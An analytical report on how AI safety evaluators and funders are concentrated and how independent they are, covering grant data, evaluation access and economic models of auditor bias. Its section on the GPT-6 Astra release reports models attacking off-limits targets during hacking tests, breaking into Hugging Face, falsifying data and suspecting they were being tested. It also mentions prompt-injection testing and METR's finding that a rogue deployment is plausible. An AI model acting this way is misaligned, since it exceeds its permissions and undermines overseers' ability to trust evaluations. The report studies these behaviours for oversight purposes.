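# Independence and Diversity among the Organisations that Evaluate and Fund AI Safety Research

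## Who builds, evaluates and pays for AI safety work

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or unintended behaviour, and how to prevent it. The field depends on a small number of organisations. A handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and decide which outsiders may examine those models before release. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. A few donors pay for most of the safety research outside the companies. Researchers who disagree with the prevailing views need models, money and jobs from these same organisations, which could limit what they can find out or say.

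### The organisations

A developer is a company that trains and releases frontier models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse and SpaceXAI makes Grok. In late September 2026, executives of all five companies and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House pledge. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

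A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. The main ones differ a good deal in what they look for and how they live:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers are on track to lose control of them. For a risk assessment in the first half of 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).
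- Apollo Research tests models for strategic deception. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and that a separate team would build products for monitoring AI agents.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
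- Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own industry group.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes auditing, in which an evaluator checks a developer against a stated standard and issues a conclusion others may rely on. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who earlier led policy research at OpenAI, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts.
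- Among commercial firms, Gray Swan builds tools that attack models automatically to find weaknesses. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, which makes them embedded evaluators.
- Governments run institutes of their own, of which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) appears most often below. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a common network, formed in November 2024.

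The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave Apollo startup funding, as Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records. It is also a leading donor to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from October 2026. METR has a wider range of funders. It names the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy, grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and UK AISI, which is also an evaluator. AI developers contribute too, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes Apollo, SecureBio and the research nonprofit FAR.AI among the recipients.

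### How one release was examined

An evaluation is first-party when a developer tests its own model, contracted when the developer commissions an outside organisation to do some of the work, and fully third-party when the outside organisation chooses the test and draws its own conclusions. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 involved all three. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, sets out the results.

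OpenAI's own staff ran most of the tests. One test followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The staff gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an off-limits target nearby, to see whether a model that was failing the exercise would attack it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

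UK AISI built a different test of much the same disposition. It put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and that if it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is weaker evidence about real settings. The two tests differ in several ways, so neither refutes the other. Still, a reader who had only OpenAI's exercise would have formed a more favourable view of Astra, and the difference came from an outsider's choice of scenario.

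Other parts of the work are harder to classify. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI calls this a collaboration. OpenAI also ran and scored 322 virology questions written by SecureBio, so that was a first-party run of a third-party test. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and for two of them it could read the model's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Apollo did not find low rates like this one reassuring, because it had little time for testing and because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of all samples at the highest effort setting.

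Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). If OpenAI paid on those terms, Apollo was a contractor that nonetheless published an unwelcome caveat. In this case, the terms of the work are more informative than the label "contracted" or "third-party", which settles very little.

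### Independence and diversity

Independence is the ability to choose what to examine, how to examine it and what to publish, without the approval of the party examined or of a funder. Five questions bring it down to facts that one can check:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who controls access to the model and to information about it?
4. Who controls publication?
5. Who can end the arrangement?

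AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes internal teams assessing a model, with third parties complementing them "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to involve outsiders. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Illinois has gone further with a state law, SB 315, which AVERI endorsed, according to MINT Research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

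Evaluators disagree about whether to take payment from AI companies. METR takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. Apollo holds that a mature evaluation industry should charge for its work, as other evaluation industries do, but it refuses fees that depend on the outcome and side grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which companies pay. Each policy has a weakness, since a paying developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator, and an evaluator that depends on donations answers to donors, who may have strong views of their own. Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund is an intermediate case, because a pooled industry fund is not quite the same as a grant from a company under evaluation.

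The developer's control is plainest in the access it gives evaluators. NPR found that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and cut back its plans to fit, but then received four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Access also limits which models an evaluator can compare. Apollo had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

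SecureBio's publication terms are unusually clear. It controls the analysis and write-up, and lets developers see a report before publication to point out confidential business information, but they cannot redact unfavourable findings. Developers and funders can often end an arrangement without a clause that gives them that power. An early statement in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without formal access commitments. A developer can end such a pilot by not sending the next model, much as a donor can end a programme by not renewing the grant.

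Diversity, as distinct from independence, means having several organisations whose money, staff and assumptions come from different sources, so that their errors differ. Ten evaluators with unconditional grants from a single donor, all staffed from the same circle of researchers, could each be independent and still share a blind spot. Suppose that each of three evaluators misses a given flaw one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it about once in 125 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they share the assumption that hides the flaw, all three miss it one time in five, and the second and third evaluators add reassurance without making the flaw more likely to be found.

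Social ties within the field raise concerns about shared assumptions. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one evaluation project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that anyone can avoid such ties completely, because most people with the necessary expertise will have met. Organisations from outside these social circles can still have conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, has a commercial relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's tools.

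### The dominant positions and who rejects them

The main view shared by most of those who control money, model access or jobs in AI safety is that frontier development should continue, under testing and safeguards. OpenAI acted on this view when it released Astra with stronger protections after judging it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI's own category for the gravest risk. Governments tend to agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption", which assumes that adoption is the aim. Safety donors and nonprofit evaluators also share the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe and that testing should concentrate on that possibility.

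People inside this consensus criticise it freely. In early 2025, while inviting funding applications, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role others expected of them. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Both organisations want better testing, though, and neither used its criticism to argue for stopping.

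A dissenting researcher is one whose conclusions or agenda conflict with a dominant position, in whichever direction. Some want frontier AI development halted, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has called for an international agreement to do this. People most afraid of extinction can be among the harshest critics of testing. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, whose writer shares that fear, argues that evaluation, the safety community's flagship project, ended up helping the companies. The worry is probably that a published evaluation makes a release look responsible even if the evaluator had no power to prevent it.

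Others doubt that tests can certify safety at all. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest systems well, and that accuracy falls as systems grow more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Apollo's caveat about Astra raises the same concern. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agrees that results generalise poorly beyond the test setting, but still sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. The disagreement depends on how the evidence will be used, since evidence strong enough to update one's beliefs may be far too weak to justify a release.

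A third group puts present harms first. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, comes close to this view in a keynote that Princeton CITP summarised. She compared the present to the Gilded Age, with great economic disruption and little protection for users and citizens, and objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She proposes independent evaluators, which METR would also endorse, but her concern starts with people already living with these systems.

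Some researchers think catastrophic risk is overstated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, for example, have argued since 2025 that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If they are right, a good part of AI safety funding and testing is going to the wrong problems.

These groups face different gatekeepers. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may fail to get support from a safety donor but have little trouble getting it from a developer. An advocate of a halt would probably find a safety donor more receptive than a developer.

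### Three routes from concentration to lost dissent

Money is the most familiar cause of lost dissent, and it can have this effect without anyone being pressured. A funder can support researchers whose methods already favour its outlook, a bias that philosophers of science call industrial selection. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy named three areas of work in advance and expected grants to last between six months and two years, so a team that depended on such grants would soon be applying again. Grant records can show how much of the field depends on one donor, but they cannot by themselves show lost dissent, because a dominant donor might fund its critics generously. Showing that would require evidence of rejected applications, renewals refused after an awkward finding, or different success rates among equally strong applicants from opposite camps.

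Developers have leverage even over evaluators who take none of their money, because they control access to the models. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It still reported in 2026 that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Better evidence of this influence would be a developer that shortened or withdrew access after a critical report, or drafts that grew milder between review and publication. SecureBio's four days with Astra are only weak evidence, because ordinary haste would explain the short access just as well as a wish to avoid scrutiny would. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice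 before a release.

Employment may be the hardest route of influence to observe. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes directly with the frontier developers for staff. A young researcher who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if no one asks them to. Yet Kokotajlo became a prominent critic after leaving OpenAI, and Selsam published his warning while working there. Career records could show whether critics get fewer job offers, or whether evaluators soften their findings shortly before joining a developer. The agreements that departing employees sign would also be evidence, as would confidential interviews with researchers who decided against publishing and so are missing from the public record.

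## Grant records: how concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving gives more to AI safety than all the other known donors combined. How much more depends on what one counts as safety work and whose money one includes. The fullest recent tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder, a platform on which donors choose projects in public. Its figures, in millions of dollars, cover thirteen funders:

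| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Seeks no outside donations |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
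| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
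| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors on its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Donors, and seed money from its predecessor |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then regrants the money. Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from its public grants database, which is incomplete. Three large grants from 2026 are missing from it, including $160 million to Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. The billion dollars expected for 2026 is Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks, so some of it may go to biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers AI's effects on young people. By November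 it had not published a list of recipients.

### The effective number of funders

The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. Squaring the shares means that the largest funders mostly determine the result. If ten funders gave equal amounts, the effective number would be ten.

To measure concentration in 2025, we square each funder's share and add the results. Coefficient's share of 72.2% (409 / 566.2) contributes 0.522, Longview's 10.6% contributes 0.011, and the other six funders with a figure for that year together contribute 0.008. The total is 0.541, and 1 / 0.541 is 1.85, so funding was about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two equal donors had provided all of it.

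On the expected figures for 2026, Coefficient's share of funding falls to 54.0%, and the square of its share falls to 0.292. The squared shares of the other funders are 0.018 for the OpenAI Foundation, 0.012 for Longview and 0.008 for the remaining ten combined. The total is 0.330, which gives an effective number of 3.0 funders (1 / 0.330).

The 2025 result changes little under other assumptions. If Astralis had spent all of its first $30 million that year, the effective number would rise to 2.0. Excluding Coefficient's broader fund for catastrophic risks and counting only its main AI fund ($324 million) would give 2.1. The 2026 result is much less certain because much of the improvement comes from the OpenAI Foundation, without which the effective number is 2.4. Coefficient's total could also be lower than expected. By November its database showed about $287 million for 2026, and the three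 missing grants would add about $240 million. If Coefficient stopped there and the other funders gave as much as expected, the effective number would be 4.7. The database is probably just behind, but the example shows how much one donor's accounting can change a measure of the whole field.

### Why other estimates are lower

Other published estimates put Coefficient's share below 72%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts it at 30 to 40%. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled reference page, gives about 60%.

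The two sources' figures measure different shares. The 60% is for 2024 alone and gives Moskovitz and Tuna's $63.6 million as a share of funding from outside the AI companies, which implies that this funding totalled about $106 million. The essay's figure gives about $336 million donated since 2017 as a share of all tracked funding from any source. The essay also contradicts itself, because it later describes the same $336 million as everything Coefficient has given to all causes since 2011. That description can't be right if Longterm Wiki's figure of more than $4 billion for the couple's total giving is even roughly correct.

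The definition of safety work matters even more. For 2024, Longterm Wiki reports that Open Philanthropy counted about $50 million for technical research, while broader analyses produced the $63.6 million figure. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a far larger field. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at roughly $9 to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That puts AI safety philanthropy at $450 to $750 million, at least four times the total behind the 60% figure. The apparent rise from 60% in 2024 to 72% in 2025 is therefore not evidence that concentration grew, because the two counts cover different fields.

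### Whose fortunes, and what they depend on

A list of grantmakers can overstate diversity, because one donor may fund several of them. SFF used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main round for 2026, according to Manifund, Tallinn paid for $34.1 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, paid for $29.0 million. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which outside evaluators recommend grants. Its launch announcement tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round. Counting all this money by donor, and treating Coefficient's whole budget as Good Ventures money, attributes $1,034 million to Moskovitz and Tuna and about $45 million to Tallinn. The effective number for 2026 then drops only from 3.0 to 2.9, because the reassigned sums are small compared with Coefficient's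 budget.

The links between these fortunes and the AI companies matter more. Funders whose backers hold or have held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic account for roughly 70% of the giving expected in 2026, though they depend on those companies to very different degrees.

The OpenAI Foundation is at one extreme, because its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value. It owns about 26% of the company, a stake that AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued at roughly $220 billion based on OpenAI's March valuation.

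Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and valued the company at $623 million. The size of his stake has never been public. He told Äripäev (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025) that several later rounds had considerably diluted it. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion by then, so even a small stake could be worth a great deal.

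Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, but he and Tuna also invested in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 they moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. According to Manifund, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that a financial interest cannot influence their funding of AI policy. Manifund's summary does not mention the Anthropic stake, so the policy may not cover it.

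Anthropic's founders have no row in the table yet. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Before the company went public, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* used reported ownership stakes to estimate the pledges at $37.8 billion. The company had gone public by November 20, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds nearly $1.4 billion to the pledges.

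The pledge names no recipients, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes. But a tenth of the earlier estimate would be about twice all the safety giving expected in 2026. Employees will also have money to give, and some may already be giving through advisers such as Longview, whose donors are mostly not public. If this wealth became the field's main support, a finding that hurt Anthropic's share price would also shrink the budget of the researchers who produced it.

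Tallinn's record suggests that a funder with a stake in a developer need not treat it leniently. His stated priorities, according to Manifund, include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, none of which would obviously help him as an Anthropic shareholder. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that SaferAI has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board and ranks Anthropic first, but has downgraded it three times. The downgrades count against simple favouritism, but they don't show whether a rater with no such ties would also have ranked Anthropic first.

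Astralis avoids the problem by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. It is the only funder in the table for which Manifund reports such a rule.

### Who decides, and whom they know

Who provides the money is a poor guide to who decides where it goes. Coefficient Giving says its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025. If those donors follow the advice closely, they add money to the field but little independent judgement. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons add independent judgement without adding a new donor, because people outside Coefficient recommend the grants. Lightcone's evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier development halted. Nobody seems to have the data to count the independent decision-makers, though their number would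 matter more to a researcher with an unpopular agenda than the number of donors.

A small group of people makes the funding decisions. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. One person's blind spots can therefore affect two funders in the table, even when their money is separate.

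Some of the ties are to AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy, and that the company had not announced the hire but confirmed it. Amodei's 241 million shares give the household a very large financial interest in the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked for evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants and found none. The essay adds that no mechanism exists to rule out such influence, a strong claim about Coefficient's internal rules that an outsider would struggle to verify.

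The OpenAI Foundation is connected to OpenAI by design. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the Foundation's AI resilience team. In July 2026 the Foundation also recruited Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, and by November Manifund could find no named successor at Schmidt Sciences. Expertise in this kind of grantmaking is scarce, so a wealthy new funder can weaken an older one by hiring its staff.

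### What the evaluators live on

In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, as CNBC reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors often pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than METR's recorded contributions for that whole year, so at least part of that money presumably came later or went through another organisation's books. Still, $71 million would be a large increase even if spread over three or four years.

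Donations on this scale make it easier for METR to keep refusing developers' money, and CNBC reports that it took none from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. METR also seems to depend little on the largest donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to METR's predecessor in 2022 and describes METR's current mix of donors as a deliberate attempt to avoid relying on any one of them. Longterm Wiki attributes more than $10 million of METR's funding to Moskovitz. The smaller figure is more consistent with METR's own list of funders, which does not include Coefficient.

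Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that Barnes, its founder and chief executive, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Donors can more easily free an evaluator from depending on developers' fees than find researchers who would turn down a developer's salary.

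Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Outsiders don't know whether a donor stopped giving or a multi-year grant had been booked in an earlier year, and the tax filing does not name the donors. Coefficient then granted it more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year, which is twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. An organisation that grows to match a grant of that size will be in serious trouble if the donor does not renew it.

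Commercial evaluators can avoid depending on philanthropy, but they depend on customers instead. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by the preferences of millions of users, raised $150 million from investors and sells evaluations to AI companies, including some of those it ranks. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, raised $40 million. Neither specialises in the catastrophic risks that METR studies. Investors have so far put more money into measuring how useful AI is, because customers pay for those evaluations, so a growing evaluation market may do little for the people who test for dangers.

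### Two shocks

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders had become major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. The field lost roughly $32 million a year in grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SFF distributed about as much in all of 2023 ($33 million), so replacing the lost grants quickly would have required a second donor of Tallinn's size. The collapse had nothing to do with anyone's research, and it left the remaining donors with a larger share of the funding.

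In 2024 Good Ventures narrowed the range of work it was willing to fund through Open Philanthropy. A change like this is harder to see in the records than a bankruptcy, because a donor can stop funding one kind of work while increasing its total giving, and the concentration figures won't show the cut.

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient published in October 2025, says that Coefficient sometimes identifies outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to support, such as conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. This is direct evidence that a main donor's preferences shape which views get money, even when staff at the largest grantmaker judge a project excellent. Coefficient has no reason to exaggerate this. The post doesn't say how many such projects found another donor.

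Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that others can correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, when AISTOF was already funding some of that work. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group caps Good Ventures' share at half of the group's budget, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give one more. Coefficient has sometimes offered formal matching grants on the same terms.

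The post is also a pitch to wealthy donors, which is a reason for caution about its claim that outsiders can find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant. Still, Coefficient does seem to want other funders, since a grantmaker that wanted control would be unlikely to encourage its grantees to limit its share of their funding. But it is also becoming more active in deciding which organisations exist. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it would like to fund. The project automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so researchers who prioritise present harms will have to seek funding from others.

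### Public money

Public funding could offset this concentration, but much of it is mixed with private money. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. According to Manifund, its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and the Cooperative AI Foundation in offering up to $10 million in total for work on the safety of interacting AI systems. In the United States, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

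A public body in the partnership may bring its own reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules, which would increase diversity. But a researcher who had fallen out with Open Philanthropy or OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether these funds would judge their application independently of those organisations.

AI Forge is closer to a separate source of funding. DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation run it with the US government's AI testing centre, and Manifund names no private partner. AI Forge offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control and similar topics. These programmes are small compared with private donors' giving. The whole Alignment Project is about a tenth the size of Coefficient's giving in 2025.

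### What grant totals leave out

Grant records leave out people who were turned down and those who never applied. Most of the money is not available through general applications. By Manifund's classification, funders that take them account for about $142 million, or 8%, of the giving expected in 2026. Coefficient issues open calls on set topics, and one of its teams takes general proposals, but it finds most grantees through its own research. Macroscopic does not respond to most of the proposals it receives. People whom grantmakers already know therefore have an advantage, whatever their views. This advantage is probably larger than any that comes from grantmakers deliberately favouring conclusions they agree with.

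Figures on rejection are rare. One small programme, grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, reported that it funded 33 of 581 applications in 2026 and screened out 143. These figures don't show whether dissenting researchers did worse than others with equally good proposals, and individual accounts can't show it either. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety platform that asked Coefficient for $1 million and did not get it, wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He may be right about the structure of the field, but a rejected applicant would say much the same whether the project was too unorthodox or just not good enough.

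Even the published lists change later. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of public statements that it found objectionable. He no longer appears among that year's recommendations, so the current list gives no sign that the grant was proposed. Manifund does not describe the statements, and they may have had nothing to do with his research. In the same round, the company that runs SFF's process admitted that it had not forwarded some applications that SFF's own evaluators wanted to fund, and the totals do not show those decisions either.

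The largest omission is what developers spend on their own safety research. No public figure seems to exist, and one would be hard to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, but the likely scale is easier to estimate. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so its operating costs were about $12.7 billion. If 4.5% of that went to safety, Anthropic alone would have matched all the funders in the table combined that year. Coefficient's 72% is a share only of the money available outside the companies. Researchers inside them depend on a budget the company controls, and grant records don't show the projects it turns down.

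## Formal models of chosen auditors, dominant funders and dissent

Economists and philosophers of science build models with simple rules about who pays, who chooses and who sees the results, then work out what would follow. These models are useful because grant records can't show what AI safety has lost by having one large donor instead of ten, since we can't observe the alternative. A model can show that an arrangement would bias the results even if everyone involved were honest, but not how large the bias is in practice. Some of the conclusions below weaken or reverse when an assumption changes.

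### When the examined party pays

Credit rating agencies grade how likely an investment is to pay out, and the company selling the investment pays them to do it. This is an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the organisation under examination chooses and pays its examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage-based products that they later had to downgrade. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of how this could happen. An issuer has an investment to sell, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The game then has four steps:

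1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It examines the investment, forms a view that is probably right, and shows the issuer the rating it proposes.
3. The issuer either pays the fee and publishes the rating, or walks away and pays nothing.
4. Investors see whatever the issuer has published and decide how much to buy.

Trusting investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

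No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. When its examination points to a bad investment, the agency compares the fee with what it would expect to lose by lying and rating the investment good. That loss is the chance that its view is right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of its future business. Suppose its view is right 80% of the time, 20% of bad investments default and its future business is worth $100 million. The expected loss is $16 million (0.8 × 0.2 × 100), so the agency wouldn't lie for a fee of $10 million. In a boom, when perhaps only 10% of bad investments default, the expected loss falls to $8 million and the same fee makes lying profitable. Trusting investors increase the incentive to lie, because they overpay for a well-rated investment and the agency can take part of the excess as a higher fee.

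In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a default is a serious failure that outsiders can trace to a flaw the evaluator knew about. If such failures are rare or hard to trace, fear for its reputation will do little to keep an evaluator honest. Even an evaluator that refuses fees may have a reason to be lenient, because it may want access to the next model. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for a large or repeat customer. They cite an American regulator's finding that 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An evaluator of frontier models has even fewer potential customers.

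In the model, competition between two honest agencies leaves the market worse off than a single honest agency would, even though two ratings contain more information than one. The issuer can show investors the better rating and withhold the other, a practice known as ratings shopping.

A deficient firm is more likely to pass if it can choose which audit report to publish, even when the auditors are no less careful. Suppose each of three auditors wrongly passes a deficient firm 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A firm that hires one of them passes 20% of the time. A firm that hires all three and publishes only the best report fails only if all three catch the problem, which happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it passes 49% of the time. If it had to publish every report, all three would be passes less than 1% of the time.

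Readers should also trust a published pass less when it is the best of several reports. Suppose that half of all firms are deficient and that each auditor also wrongly fails a sound firm 20% of the time. The chance that a firm with a published pass is deficient is 20% if it had only one auditor, but 33% if it published the best of three reports.

Issuers gain more from shopping for a favourable rating when examiners disagree more. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled issuers who see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Ratings of simple assets are similar, so issuers gain little by shopping. For example, if three honest estimates have a typical error of 2 points on a 100-point scale, the highest will be too high by about 1.7 points on average. With a typical error of 20 points, it will be too high by about 17. Skreta and Veldkamp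 point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone can't explain why inflation appeared when it did, and they propose that growing asset complexity triggered it.

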